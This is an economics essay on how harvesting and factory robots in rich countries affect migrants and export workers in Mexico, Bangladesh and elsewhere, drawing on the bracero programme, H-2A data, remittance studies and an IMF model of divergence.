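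A harvesting robot's cost per kilogram depends heavily on its price and the length of the season. Suppose a strawberry robot costs $200,000, financed at 8 percent interest over a five-year life, and picks 30 kilograms an hour for 1,500 hours a year. The machine then costs $1.11 a kilogram, and an eighth of an operator's time at $24 an hour adds 10 cents. A Californian worker who picks 16 kilograms an hour at the same hourly cost works out at $1.50 a kilogram, so the robot would be cheaper if repairs and missed fruit cost less than 29 cents a kilogram. At $3 an hour, a Mexican worker picking at the same rate would cost only 19 cents a kilogram, compared with 73 cents for the robot even if it picked 50 kilograms an hour.

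A picking robot can therefore replace migrant workers in California long before it matches the cost of picking in Mexico. It can also take some of Mexico's sales without matching that cost. Californian growers already compete with Mexican ones despite paying far more for picking, partly because they are closer to many customers. If robots saved them 20 cents a kilogram, some would plant more berries and sell them in months when Mexican fruit is also on the market.

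Picking robots have probably not yet taken significant sales from any export crop. This judgement is based on how few robots have got beyond trials, not on trade figures. At the speed and hours in the example, one machine picks 45 tonnes a year, so replacing 10,000 tonnes of imports would take more than 220 machines working full seasons. However, older machines already compete with hand-pickers in poor countries. Machines harvest nearly all American cotton, which sells on the same world market as cotton that families in Benin and Mali pick by hand.

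Climate also protects many exporters. Kenya's tea and most tropical fruit have no large competitors in cold countries, and strawberries don't ripen in German fields in January, so robots can't pick them there. But cheaper picking could make heated greenhouses more profitable in winter, although it would not reduce their energy bills. Exporters are most exposed if they sell soft fruit and fresh vegetables in the same months as growers in the countries they supply.

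## Farm machines that replace migrant workers

Strawberry-picking robots in California can lower incomes in Mexico even if Mexican growers sell as many berries as before, because many of the workers the robots replace are migrants who send money home.

### From a lost job to a poorer town

Suppose 200 people from a Mexican town of 5,000 pick fruit in the United States each season, and each sends home $10,000. If growers replace all of them with machines, the town loses $2 million a year. If the 200 then find work at home that pays $3,000 each, the direct loss falls to $1.4 million. But their families also buy less from local shops and put off building work, so shopkeepers and bricklayers earn less and cut their own spending. When *N* workers each sent home *R* and now earn *h*, and people spend a share *c* of their income on things that others in the town produce, the total loss is about

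*N* × (*R* − *h*) / (1 − *c*).

If *c* is 0.3, the town loses $2 million a year. It loses about $2.9 million if the returning workers merely take jobs from their neighbours, because their earnings then add nothing to the town's income. Families also use remittances to keep children in school, buy livestock or open a shop, so some of the damage appears only years later.

Workers replaced by machines don't always stop sending money home. Someone who has settled in the United States may move from picking to construction, but a guest worker usually can't, because the right to stay depends on the job, as Investigate Midwest's *Midwest and Southwest states see major increase in temporary H-2A workers* (2026) points out.

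The World Bank estimates that remittances in 2024 equalled about 45 percent of gross domestic product in Tajikistan, 38 percent in Tonga and 27 percent in Nicaragua, which are among the countries that depend on them most. Farm machines threaten only part of this income. Most Tajik migrants work in Russia, many of them on building sites, and migrants from Nepal, another heavily dependent country, go mainly to the Gulf states, India and Malaysia. Tonga is more exposed because many Tongans pick fruit in Australia and New Zealand, although relatives who have settled abroad also send money. In Mexico, remittances are only about 3.5 percent of gross domestic product, so the loss of farm jobs abroad would hurt particular towns far more than the country as a whole.

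### Seasonal farm visas in the United States

American farms that cannot find enough local workers can hire foreigners for seasonal work on H-2A visas. Mexicans received 285,781 of these visas in fiscal year 2024, or 90.6 percent of the total, according to USAFacts' *What is a visa?* If each of them sent home $10,000, as in the example, that would be $2.9 billion, or about 4 percent of the remittances Mexico received that year.

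Before a farm can hire anyone through the H-2A program, the Department of Labor has to certify the position. The department's *H-2A Selected Statistics FY2025 Q4* lists 398,258 certified positions for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. That was 44 percent more than in 2020, according to Simnitt's calculation in *The H-2A Program 2020–2025*. The department's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2026) lists another 349,867 for the nine months to June 2026, 10 percent more than in the same months a year earlier. The whole increase came in the first half of the fiscal year, when certifications rose by 17 percent. Between April and June they fell by 4 percent compared with a year earlier.

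Certified positions overstate the number of workers because only about 80 percent lead to a visa, according to FreshPlaza's *H-2A program reaches nearly 400,000 certified positions*. New visas also grew more slowly than certifications over the longer period, and rose by less than 1 percent from 2024 to 2025.

Machines have therefore not yet reduced the number of guest workers on American farms. Farms do not necessarily employ more migrants in total, since some guest workers fill jobs that unauthorised workers used to do. About 81 percent of the positions certified in the nine months to June were for labourers in fields, nurseries and greenhouses, whose jobs include those that picking robots could take. Another 10.5 percent were for operators of farm equipment, so a migrant may still operate the machine that replaces a crew of migrants.

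### The end of the bracero programme

The United States once removed Mexican farm workers by law, so it is possible to check whether growers replaced them with machines. From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico let American employers hire Mexican labourers, known as *braceros*, usually for six weeks to six months. After the Second World War nearly all of them worked on farms, and at the peak in the mid-1950s almost half a million came each year. President Kennedy believed braceros held down American farm workers' wages. In 1962 his administration raised the wage that farmers had to pay braceros, and President Johnson's administration ended the programme on the last day of 1964.

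Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether American workers gained. Nobody had put together figures on braceros for every state, so the researchers collected them from government archives. Their working paper of 2017 sets out the comparison, which in simplified form is

*y*ₛₜ = *α*ₛ + *β*ₜ + *γ* × (*after*ₜ × *share*ₛ) + error

where *y*ₛₜ is the farm wage in state *s* at time *t*, *α*ₛ allows for lasting differences between states, and *β*ₜ allows for changes that affected every state. *After*ₜ is 1 from 1965 onwards and 0 before, and *share*ₛ is the braceros' share of the state's seasonal farm workers in 1955. If losing braceros raised wages, *γ* should be positive.

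Clemens and colleagues also calculated how much wages should have risen in a state where braceros made up 30 percent of seasonal workers. The wage would have risen by about 12 percent if growers had kept the same equipment, methods and crops, and by about 3 percent if they could buy more equipment of the same kind. If they could also switch to new methods or other crops, it might not have risen at all. Suppose some tomato growers pick by hand, others use a harvester, and both make the same profit at the going wage. When workers become scarce, a few more growers buy harvesters instead of bidding up the wage. The wage can then stay where it is until every grower has switched.

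Wages did not rise faster in the states that lost the most workers (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas), where braceros had been about a third of the seasonal workforce. They grew about as fast as in states with few braceros and more slowly than in states with none. The estimates are precise enough to reject even the 3 percent rise. Farms in the affected states also did not hire more American seasonal workers than farms elsewhere. Wages did rise in California in 1965, which officials at the time claimed as a success, but they were also rising in states without braceros.

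Growers' responses depended on whether a machine existed for their crop. The table describes changes in the affected states relative to others.

| Crop | Machines available by 1964 | After the programme ended |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Harvesters on sale since the late 1950s, but few in use | Rapid adoption in California, small and brief fall in output |
| Cotton | Machines picked 78 percent of upland cotton | Further mechanisation, small and brief fall in output |
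| Sugar beet | About 40 percent of farms thinned and weeded by machine | Further mechanisation, larger and longer fall in output |
| Asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers | No comparable machines | Large and lasting fall in output |

The evidence is strongest for tomatoes, the crop that employed the most braceros. The harvester roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest. California's growers adopted it as soon as the braceros had gone, while adoption did not speed up in the same way in Ohio, which had hardly any braceros. For sugar beet, the mechanisation figures cover only one year after the programme ended, so the evidence is much weaker.

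Illegal migration by former braceros seems unlikely to explain the flat wages in the first few years after the programme closed. Mexico recorded 179,298 braceros leaving in 1964 and 179,535 returning home, and arrests at the border barely rose after the closure.

The same figures show the programme had shrunk by more than half before it ended. Some growers must have adjusted before 1965, which would make the final ban's effect look smaller than the effect of losing all the braceros. But Clemens and colleagues got similar results when they dated the change to 1962. They also found no sign that wages rose as bracero numbers fell during the programme, so earlier adjustment probably doesn't explain the result.

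### The inventions that followed

Growers could adopt the tomato harvester quickly because engineers had already invented it. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2023) examined whether the loss of workers also led to new inventions. San searched the text of American patents for the names of 16 crops and counted the patents for harvesting and mowing machines from 1948 to 1985. San compared crops by the share of seasonal labour that came from abroad in 1964, which ranged from 2 percent for tobacco to 55 percent for lettuce.

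In the 2021 manuscript of the study, each extra percentage point of foreign labour in a crop was associated with a 3.3 percent increase in annual patents after 1964. A crop whose foreign share was 16 points higher, a typical difference, gained about 70 percent more patents, or nearly three more a year for the average crop, which had about four a year before 1965. Patents rose within a few years and stayed high for at least 15 years, which suggests that inventors did more than finish machines they were already developing.

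Inventors may have had other reasons to work on these crops. San therefore predicted each crop's reliance on foreign workers from how close to Mexico it grew and how many people of Mexican origin had lived in the counties where it grew in 1940. Using both as instruments raised the estimate to 4.5 percent. The effect was largest for harvesting, the most labour-intensive job, and close to zero for working the soil. Sixteen crops is a small sample, but a general boom in farm invention would not easily explain these differences between jobs.

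However, a patent does not always lead to a working machine. Strawberry growers lost their braceros in 1964, and six decades later they still rely mostly on people to pick the fruit. A labour shortage gives inventors a reason to try, but soft berries are still hard for machines to grip.

The two studies are good evidence that growers and inventors turn to machines when migrant workers become scarce. They don't show that machines would have ended the migration if the law had not done so. Tomato growers had been able to buy harvesters for years and mostly went on hiring Mexicans. San also found that farmland in the counties most affected lost value after 1964 and did not recover, so the new machines did not make up for the lost workers. When Mexicans began crossing the border illegally in larger numbers in the early 1970s, they still found farm work.

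Cotton is the exception, because machines took over most of the harvest while braceros were still arriving. They picked 8 percent of upland cotton in 1950 and 78 percent in 1964. Tighter rules on hiring braceros sped up the change in places such as the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas, but a good enough machine can clearly displace migrants even while the border is open to them.

### What happened in the places that migrants left

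The bracero programme raised remittances and investment in schooling in Mexico, according to research by Kosack that Clemens and colleagues cite. Ending the programme presumably reversed some of these gains, but neither study covers the workers' home towns after 1964.

Malawi provides better evidence of what happens when jobs abroad disappear. Many Malawian men worked in South African gold mines until 1974, when their government halted recruitment after a plane carrying miners crashed. *The Long-Run Effects of Labor Migration on Human Capital Formation in Communities of Origin* (Dinkelman and Mariotti, 2016) compares districts with easy and difficult access to the mine jobs, through both an earlier boom in recruitment and the ban. Two decades later, people who had been of school age in the districts with easy access had about 5 to 7 percent more education than their peers in the other districts.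 The savings that miners brought home probably helped to pay for it. A sudden end to migration therefore does not necessarily erase the earlier gains, at least if workers return with money.

During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Filipino migrants were working in many countries, and some of those countries' currencies rose much more than others against the peso. Yang (2008), in *International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment*, found that when the currency of a migrant's host country rose 10 percent, the family in the Philippines received about 6 percent more money. These families kept children in school longer, sent fewer of them to work and put more hours into their own businesses. A family that loses its remittances because a machine replaces the migrant might do the reverse, though people do not always respond to a loss as they do to a gain.

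Both cases involve policy or exchange rates rather than machines. The closest example involving machines is within Brazil, where cane harvesters in São Paulo ended the seasonal work that had been the largest source of private income for the town of Princesa Isabel. Machines usually replace workers more gradually than a ban does, which gives families time to look for other work. But a government can lift a ban, as Malawi's did after a few years, while a grower who has bought a harvester has little reason to go back to hiring pickers.

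### Does closing the border create the robots?

The development economist Lant Pritchett argues that rich countries are inventing machines to replace workers who are plentiful worldwide. Truck driving is one of his examples. A long-haul driver in the United States earns about $23 an hour, while drivers in developing countries earn around $4. Many of those drivers would gladly take the American job, but immigration law prevents companies from hiring them, so companies look for self-driving trucks.

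Pritchett argues that automation is a choice people make in distorted labour markets and that it would be better to let more people move, according to Brookings' *People over robots*. EconoFact's *Automation or (Immigrant) Labor?* (2023) summarises the starting premise, which is that rich countries are ageing and running short of workers while labour remains abundant worldwide. The argument also assumes that border restrictions keep the two apart, so that wages in rich countries reflect local scarcity rather than the world's supply, and that companies and inventors respond to those wages. Its last premise is that engineers are scarce too, so those who work on driverless trucks are not working on something else.

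Suppose a driverless system costs $15 for each hour of driving it replaces and saves an American company $8 an hour. The company gains from the machine only because it can't hire a foreign driver who would otherwise produce $4 of value an hour at home. For the world economy as a whole, $15 of equipment is used to save labour worth $4.

The bracero studies support the premise that a shortage of workers influences what people invent. The fall in farm values also fits Pritchett's view that machines were a poor substitute for the missing workers. But neither study shows that engineers would otherwise have invented something more useful. San also notes that the inventions may have had benefits beyond the farms, such as cheaper food.

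Politics is the most obvious obstacle to Pritchett's solution. *GOP lawmakers push Trump administration for H-2A rule changes* (Clayton, 2026) reports that a Republican bill to reform the H-2A programme had stalled by August 2026 because other Republicans opposed it, even as lawmakers called guest workers "indispensable to agriculture". The claim that border restrictions waste labour may still be right, but the practical alternative to a robot may be an unpicked field instead of a migrant. After 1964, growers without machines cut production, which left less work for everyone.

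Ageing is part of Pritchett's case, but it also limits how long migration can replace machines. Mexico's birth rate has fallen below the level that keeps a population stable, so the country will have fewer young people to send. Growers could recruit from Africa, where the workforce is still growing fast, but they would need new recruiters and probably new visa agreements, and workers would have to travel further.

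Some of the work also harms the people who do it, as cane cutting did in Brazil, and a machine that takes over such a job prevents that harm. Farm Policy News' *H-2A Guest Farmworker Certifications up 17% So Far in 2026* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that guest workers in the United States earn far more than they would at home, but that the programme has a history of fraud, labour trafficking and abuse. Dangerous work is a weaker argument for migration when machines can do it, but whether a worker who loses a dangerous job is better off depends on what else the worker can do. Visas that let workers change employers could reduce abuse without removing the jobs.

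### Immigration enforcement and farm wages in 2025 and 2026

Recent American policy has had opposing effects on growers' demand for machines. Deportations and tighter border controls increase it by making unauthorised workers harder to find, while cheaper guest workers reduce it.

The Department of Labor sets a minimum hourly wage for H-2A jobs, called the adverse effect wage rate, to keep guest workers from pulling down local pay. It changed the calculation in October 2025, in *Adverse Effect Wage Rate Methodology for the Temporary Employment of H-2A Nonimmigrants* (2025). The rates for 2026–2027 are the first full annual update under the new method, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *AEWR Changes for 2026-2027*. The Economic Policy Institute warned in *Congressional budget amendment and new DOL wage rule* that the rule and a proposed change to the visa programme would together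 drastically lower farm workers' wages.

Even a modest cut in labour costs could delay the purchase of a robot. In the earlier strawberry example, a Californian picker cost $24 an hour, or $1.50 a kilogram. At $21 an hour, hand picking would cost $1.31 a kilogram. The robot would still cost about $1.20, because most of its cost is the machine itself. Its saving over hand picking, which has to cover repairs and missed fruit, would shrink from 29 cents a kilogram to 11.

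Hiring guest workers also exposes farmers to the cost of delays, which a lower wage doesn't remove. Each day a worker is delayed can cost a farmer $300 to $400, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *H-2A Use Reaches a Record, Delays Mean More than Ever*. At that rate, a farmer whose 50 pickers arrive five days late could lose $75,000 to $100,000, up to half the price of the strawberry robot in the example.

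No figures seem to isolate the effect of enforcement or the wage rule on spending on farm robots. The AG Information Network of the West's *Technology Decisions and H-2A Continues to Grow* (2026) reported that rising labour costs and low crop prices were pushing Californian farmers to look for labour-saving technology. But low prices also leave farmers with less money to buy it, and those who are interested in machines may not order them. The clearest measured response so far is the growth in H-2A certifications, which suggests that many growers who need workers are still hiring Mexicans where they can.

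Dairy farms may soon provide a clearer test of whether migration policy still affects how fast farms automate. They need workers all year, so they mostly cannot use H-2A visas, and they can already buy robots that milk cows. A House spending bill for fiscal year 2027 would open the visas to year-round farm jobs, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Using FY 2027 appropriations to build a deportation-to-guestworker pipeline*. If the bill passes and dairies then buy fewer milking robots than similar farms without access to the visas, that would be direct evidence of an effect.

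## How wages and workers adjust

When machines take over export work, some workers lose their jobs and others keep them at lower pay. The balance between the two depends largely on what other work they could do.

### An exposed town

Suppose a town lives by sewing shirts for export, and robots abroad cut the demand for its workers by *d* percent at the old wage. If the wage then falls by *w* percent, the town's shirts become cheaper and its factories win back some orders. The elasticity of demand, *D*, is the percentage by which hiring rises for each 1 percent cut in the wage, so the factories end up wanting *d* − *Dw* percent fewer workers. Lower pay also makes some people give up factory work. The elasticity of supply, *S*, is the percentage who do so for each 1 percent cut, so *Sw* percent leave. The wage stops falling when the two numbers match, at

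*w* = *d* / (*S* + *D*),

and employment has then fallen by *dS* / (*S* + *D*) percent.

Let *d* be 10 and *D* be 1. If the workers have few alternatives and *S* is 0.25, wages fall by 8 percent and jobs by 2 percent. If they have many alternatives and *S* is 4, wages fall by 2 percent and jobs by 8 percent. The factories' total payroll falls by almost 10 percent in both cases, but the workers lose much less in the second, because those who leave earn nearly as much elsewhere.

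But workers who lose factory jobs can lose much of their income if those jobs pay far more than the alternatives, as they may where the law sets a minimum wage. A factory in Dhaka that already pays the new minimum of $136 a month cannot legally lower wages, so the whole 10 percent cut comes from jobs. A worker who loses a job there and then earns $80 a month selling vegetables has lost $56 a month.

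### Informal work

Few workers in poor countries have unemployment insurance or much in savings, so someone who loses a factory job soon has to earn money from a market stall, a relative's farm or sewing at home. Almost anyone can start such work, and if it pays nearly as much as the factory, a small cut in factory pay makes many people leave. The supply of labour to formal factories is then elastic, and the loss of factory work leads to worse jobs more than to unemployment. If 80 people leave a factory to sell vegetables, none of them counts as unemployed, but they lose the insurance that came with their jobs and take customers from existing sellers.

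Diaz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Automation, Economic Shocks, and Infant Mortality*, used Faber's measure of exposure to American robots to study how men and women in Mexico's export towns fared between 2000 and 2015. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of women with a private-sector job by 0.61 percentage points but raised the share who were unemployed by only 0.02 points. The share who neither had a job nor looked for one rose by 0.33 points, though this estimate is less certain. Some women became self-employed in manufacturing. About three-quarters of Mexico's self-employed paid into no health plan in 2000, so most of this work was probably informal.

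Robots installed within Latin America and Vietnam also pushed people there into informal work. In China, most of those who lost work to domestic installations became unemployed instead, perhaps because their households could borrow while they waited for a better job.

Wages in Mexico also grew more slowly where exposure to American robots was higher. Boix, González-Rostani and Owen (2026), in *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production*, compared the same towns over the same years. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, employment grew by 1.2 percent less and manufacturing wages by about 3 percent less. The wage figure assumes that the researchers measured wages in logarithms, as economists usually do.

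Those two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all jobs in a town and the second covers only manufacturing wages. Taken at face value, they imply that *S* is about 0.4. If factories provided a quarter of the jobs and bore the whole loss, factory employment fell by almost 5 percent and *S* is about 1.6.

The wage estimate is uncertain. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and wages in the exposed towns had grown faster than elsewhere in the 1990s. Boix and colleagues take this faster growth as a sign that the towns were not already in decline. It could also mean that an export boom was ending, which would have slowed wage growth even without robots.

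### Moving away

When a local labour market is bad, many people leave or decide not to move there. Boix and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in exposure reduced a town's working-age population by 0.9 percent. In a town with 100,000 people of working age and 40,000 jobs, their estimates imply about 470 fewer jobs and 880 fewer people. The population can fall by more than the number of jobs because couples move together, and because towns on the American border used to attract many newcomers.

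The researchers also argue that many workers stay in declining towns because moving is hard. But their own estimates suggest that many people left these towns or stayed away. Diaz-Gutierrez, however, found only weak evidence that exposure changed the population.

Moving abroad is a less reliable option for workers, because robots in the United States that give people in exporting towns a reason to leave may also do the jobs they would have found on arrival. Between 2000 and 2019, robot adoption there had no clear effect on total migration from Central America and the Dominican Republic, though after 2010 it reduced demand for highly educated migrants.

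Emigration offers little to women who lose garment jobs in Bangladesh. According to The Financial Express' *Women's participation shrinking across key sectors amid structural barriers*, about 1.13 million people left the country to work abroad in 2025, but only 61,977 of them were women, down from 105,466 in 2022. Recruiters blame the decline on high migration costs, while activists point to reports of abuse. Most of the women go to the Middle East as domestic workers, though some find garment jobs in Jordan.

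### Staying in school

A factory that hires teenagers gives them a reason to leave school. Atkin's *Endogenous Skill Acquisition and Export Manufacturing in Mexico* found that for every 25 jobs that export factories created between 1986 and 2000, one student dropped out after grade 9 instead of continuing to grade 12. The study compared places where factories opened at different times. It concerns export growth, not robots, but it suggests that if robots abroad stopped a plant with 1,000 jobs from opening, about 40 more students might stay in school.

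When a plant closes, parents lose income as well as teenagers losing job offers. A family that can no longer pay for books and bus fares may take a child out of school even if there is little work available. Remittances helped to keep children in school in the Philippines, so a loss of income could do the opposite. Schooling therefore seems more likely to rise where robots prevent new hiring than where they cause dismissals. Young people in China's exposed cities did take more technical training, but they were responding to domestic robots.

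### Infant deaths in Mexico's export towns

Lost factory jobs may also affect the health of workers' children. Maquiladoras provided health insurance, and in 1990 women held more than half of their jobs, compared with 19 percent of jobs in Mexican manufacturing as a whole. Earlier research that Diaz-Gutierrez cites found that children's health improved when these factories opened and hired women.

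Diaz-Gutierrez measured how infant mortality changed when robots reduced that demand, comparing death certificates for children under one with the number of births in about 1,800 commuting zones. The study again used robot growth in nine European countries as its instrument. Between 2000 and 2015, an average increase in exposure, 0.13 robots per 1,000 workers, raised infant mortality by about 0.17 deaths per 1,000 births, or about 1.2 percent of the 2000 rate of 14.0. Infant mortality was falling in Mexico, so it fell less in the more exposed zones.

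That is a small change in the rate, but Mexico recorded about 32,000 infant deaths a year over the period. If the difference between towns held across the country, 1.2 percent would be almost 400 deaths a year.

The extra deaths came mainly from infections, respiratory disease, malnutrition and problems around birth. Exposure had no clear effect on deaths from congenital conditions, which a mother's income is less likely to influence. This supports the explanation that families lost money and access to care. An average increase in exposure cut household labour income by about 0.2 percent. Fewer women had insurance through an employer, and pregnant women saw a doctor less often. Babies in exposed towns were not clearly more likely to be premature or underweight, so Diaz-Gutierrez suspects most of the harm came after birth.

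The study also suggests that mothers had less time for their children because they took up self-employment. But it did not measure how mothers spent their time, and a rise in the share of women outside the labour force matched more than half of the fall in their private employment. Lower income and lost insurance are better supported explanations. The study also does not show that men were unaffected. The estimated fall in men's private employment was 0.35 points for each robot per 1,000 workers, and this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real loss.

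The whole effect on infant deaths appeared among mothers without health insurance. Job losses could explain this, but so could Seguro Popular, a public scheme that Mexico introduced in 2004 for people without insurance through work. The insured share of the population rose from 42 percent in 2000 to 82 percent in 2015. If the scheme did most good in poor towns with few factories, infant deaths would have fallen faster there than in export towns, with or without robots. Diaz-Gutierrez allowed for different trends in eight broad regions, which reduces this problem, but lists no control for how the scheme spread. Car making also accounts for about four-fifths of the weight in the estimate, so other changes in car towns could distort it.

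The result is plausible because several steps of the explanation have some independent support. It would be more convincing if researchers followed individual mothers before and after they lost their jobs.

### Women in Bangladesh's garment factories

Women's share of Bangladesh's ready-made garment (RMG) workers has fallen from about 80 percent to below 55 percent, according to The Daily Star's *Women built the RMG might. Now they are losing ground* (2026). The newspaper names automation among the causes, along with layoffs, gender bias and gaps in skills.

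The timing suggests that automation was not the main cause of the fall in women's share of Bangladesh's garment jobs. *Women losing jobs in Bangladesh's ready-made garment industry* (IANS, 2026), which summarises a newspaper report, puts that share at roughly 80 percent between 1980 and 1994 and 70 percent by 2005. *Female participation n RMG sector falls* (Wood, 2024) reports a Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies study that put it at 56 percent in 2014 and 53 percent in 2023. These figures come from different sources, but they suggest that about 24 points of the 27-point fall had occurred by 2014, when sewing robots were still experimental.

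The number of women in the industry rose from roughly 1.4 million in 2005 to 2.1 million now, even though their share of jobs fell by 17 points, because total employment grew from about 2 million to about 4 million. The recent decline in their share is different because the industry has stopped growing quickly. If employment had stayed at 4 million throughout, a fall from 56 to 53 percent would mean 120,000 fewer women.

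Machines can lower women's share of jobs even if the total doesn't fall. New equipment is expensive, so managers want to run it day and night, but they avoid putting women on night shifts for safety reasons. Newer machines also require training that women seldom get. A 2022 report by the consultancy FSG found that nearly a third of women in the industry had not finished primary school, compared with 18 percent of men, and that men could operate a wider range of machines. Women hold fewer than 15 percent of supervisor jobs. According to IANS, many owners and workers believe that men work faster.

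The effect of automation on women's employment is hard to separate from the effect of bias. Suppose a factory replaces 100 sewing machines with 60 automatic ones, each run by one worker, and men get 45 of the new jobs. Automation removed 40 jobs, but the manager decided whom to train for the rest. If the factory had trained women as readily as men, women's share of the jobs might not have changed.

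Other pressures would exist without new machines. Women leave when they have children or because supervisors abuse them. In one survey that IANS cites, four out of five women said they had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment or assault at work. Factories have closed because of political uncertainty, trouble with bank loans and a lack of orders, and some owners have used the disruption to dismiss women. *Harte Zeiten für die Frauen an den Nähmaschinen* (Biswas, 2026) describes weak demand, rising costs and growing competition from India and Vietnam.

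Layoffs alone are too small to explain much of the change in women's share. At least 20,000 Bangladeshi workers, most of them in garments, lost their jobs in the first half of 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *Data shows 20,000 Bangladesh RMG workers laid off in first half 2026*). Even if all of them had been women in garment factories, women's share would have fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

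Women are also leaving paid work outside the garment industry. *Bangladeshi women's participation in labour force falling* (Zaman, 2025) reports that Bangladesh's labour force shrank by 1.7 million people in 2024, and that women accounted for most of the decline. Automation in garment factories can't explain a fall that large, because it is close to the total number of women in the industry.

The state news agency BSS nevertheless calls automation a major reason for the fall in women's share of garment jobs. That may be true of some factories, but a convincing test would compare factories that bought the machines with similar ones that didn't. Comparing products is a first step. According to Apparel Resources, a trade publication, women's share has risen in woven garments and home textiles and fallen sharply in jackets. If jacket makers had also bought the most new machines, the evidence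 that automation reduced women's share would be much stronger.

The women who leave seldom find comparable jobs. Textile Focus' *Action urged to address long-term decline in women's share of workers* reports that those aged 18 to 35 often go into farming, domestic work or tailoring. Nearly all such work is informal, and 96.6 percent of Bangladesh's working women have informal jobs, according to World Bank figures that BSS cites.

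### Crime and votes in Mexico

Economists have long argued that people are more likely to commit crimes when honest work pays badly, because they have less to lose. Gangs can also recruit more cheaply where unemployment is high. Boix and colleagues tested whether American robots increased crime in Mexico, and whether they changed how people voted.

Exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.28 more homicides per 10,000 people in 2018, about a tenth of the national rate that year. It was also associated with a higher score on an index of organised crime that other researchers had built from news reports, but not with more property crime. Boix and colleagues see this pattern as support for their explanation that people take jobs with gangs, rather than for a general breakdown of order.

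The homicide estimate is only weakly significant, and the study's figures for the change in homicides are hard to interpret. The study reports an average of 608 per 10,000 people in 2018, which would mean that 6 percent of the population was murdered that year, so the figure is probably a count rather than a rate. The evidence on organised crime is statistically stronger, but large border cities may simply have more journalists to report on gangs.

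The bigger difficulty is that the towns most exposed to American robots, such as Ciudad Juárez, Tijuana and Reynosa, are also valuable to drug traffickers. The results held when the researchers allowed for distance from the border, differences between states and known trafficking routes. But other research they cite found that Chinese competition also put Mexican workers out of work and increased drug violence. The study describes a measure of that competition, but it isn't among the controls listed in the notes to the main results. Lost export jobs may well have increased violence, but how much of the increase was due to robots is uncertain.

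The political results are clearer. In Mexico's 2024 presidential election, one standard deviation more exposure to robots was associated with 1.2 percentage points more support for Claudia Sheinbaum, the candidate of the left-wing populist party MORENA, and 0.7 points less for her main rival on the right. Sheinbaum won by more than 30 points, so these differences were too small to change the result.

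Studies have found that robots and imports moved many working-class voters in the United States and Europe to the right. Boix and colleagues give several reasons why Mexico differs. Hostility to immigrants has little appeal in a country whose own people emigrate. Latin America also has an older tradition of left-wing populism, and its weak welfare states leave more people wanting higher minimum wages and cash transfers. MORENA promised both, along with more state investment.

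Voters in the export towns may also have supported MORENA because, after taking power in 2018, it created a special economic zone along the northern border, where exposure to robots is highest. This can't be the whole explanation, because support for the left had already risen more in exposed towns between 2006 and 2018, though that estimate is less precise. The study covers only one country, so it doesn't show that workers elsewhere would turn left. In a country without a strong left-wing party, the same discontent might help a different kind of politician.

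## What models predict if substitution becomes general

A Mexican machinist who loses an assembly job to American robots can still move to another town, learn another trade or sell food on the street. These alternatives exist because robots have so far taken over only part of the work in a few industries. If machines could do most manual work cheaply, they would compete with workers in those towns and trades too. No study of past robots has measured the effects of that.

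### Why small effects do not scale up

Faber's estimate for Mexico is a loss of 0.17 percentage points in the employment share per decade. If exposure to American robots rose a hundred times as much, simple multiplication would give a loss of 17 points, but that is not a credible prediction because other conditions would also change. Falling wages would restore some of the jobs, but displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move to, and foreign customers might have much more or much less to spend.

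Machines also spread at an uneven pace. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026) assumes that the cost of machines falls at a constant rate and that firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Most tasks are neither very easy nor very hard to automate, so the share that machines do rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again. In the central scenario, within 15 years machines in rich countries take over everything people now do. They take over about 10 percent of it in the first three years and 32 percent in the middle three, so projecting the early pace forward would underestimate the middle period by a factor of about three.

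A whole-economy model can also include effects that comparisons between towns miss, such as a fall in the world price of shirts or a rise in interest rates. It calculates these together with wages, investment and trade, so it can estimate the effects of a change far larger than any in the data. But its results depend heavily on its assumptions, and a different assumption about which workers the machines replace can turn a predicted loss for poor countries into a gain.

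### Two countries and better robots

Economists at the International Monetary Fund built such a model with as few assumptions as they could. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), Alonso, Berg and colleagues describe a rich and a poor country with equally many workers. The countries differ only in productivity, the output they get from the same inputs. Goods and savings cross the border freely, but workers don't. "Robots" here means any machine or software that does workers' tasks. Output in each country is

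*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *X*^(1 − α)

where *A* is productivity, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and trucks, and α is 0.35. *X* combines the work of people, *L*, and robots, *Z*:

*X* = [*e*^(1/σ) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *e*)^(1/σ) × (*bZ*)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *b* is the productivity of robots and *e* is the weight given to human work relative to robot work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms raise the number of robots per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of robots. Alonso and colleagues tried values of σ from 1 to 3.

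The model's assumptions are that output per person is 15 times as high in the rich country as in the poor one, about the gap between the United States and low-income countries, and that income from robots is 4 percent of the rich country's total. Wages are then about 14 times as high in the rich country. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers, is 3, the rich country has 14³, or roughly 2,800, times as many robots per worker, and income from robots is only about 0.02 percent of the poor country's total.

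Now suppose robots become twice as productive everywhere. Firms with many robots gain a lot, and they also buy more of the ordinary capital that robots work with. Firms with hardly any robots gain hardly anything. Once interest rates have returned to their old level, output has grown by the factor

(λ₀ / λ₁)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where λ is labour's share of what labour and robots earn together, before and after the change. With σ at 3, λ falls from 94 to 75 percent in the rich country, and its output grows by 39 percent. Alonso and colleagues report that figure, and the other results in the table follow from their equations.

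| σ | Rich country's output | Poor country's output | Rich country's output per person, relative to the poor country's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5% | +5% | 15 times |
| 2 | +15% | +0.9% | 17 times |
| 3 | +39% | +0.1% | 21 times |

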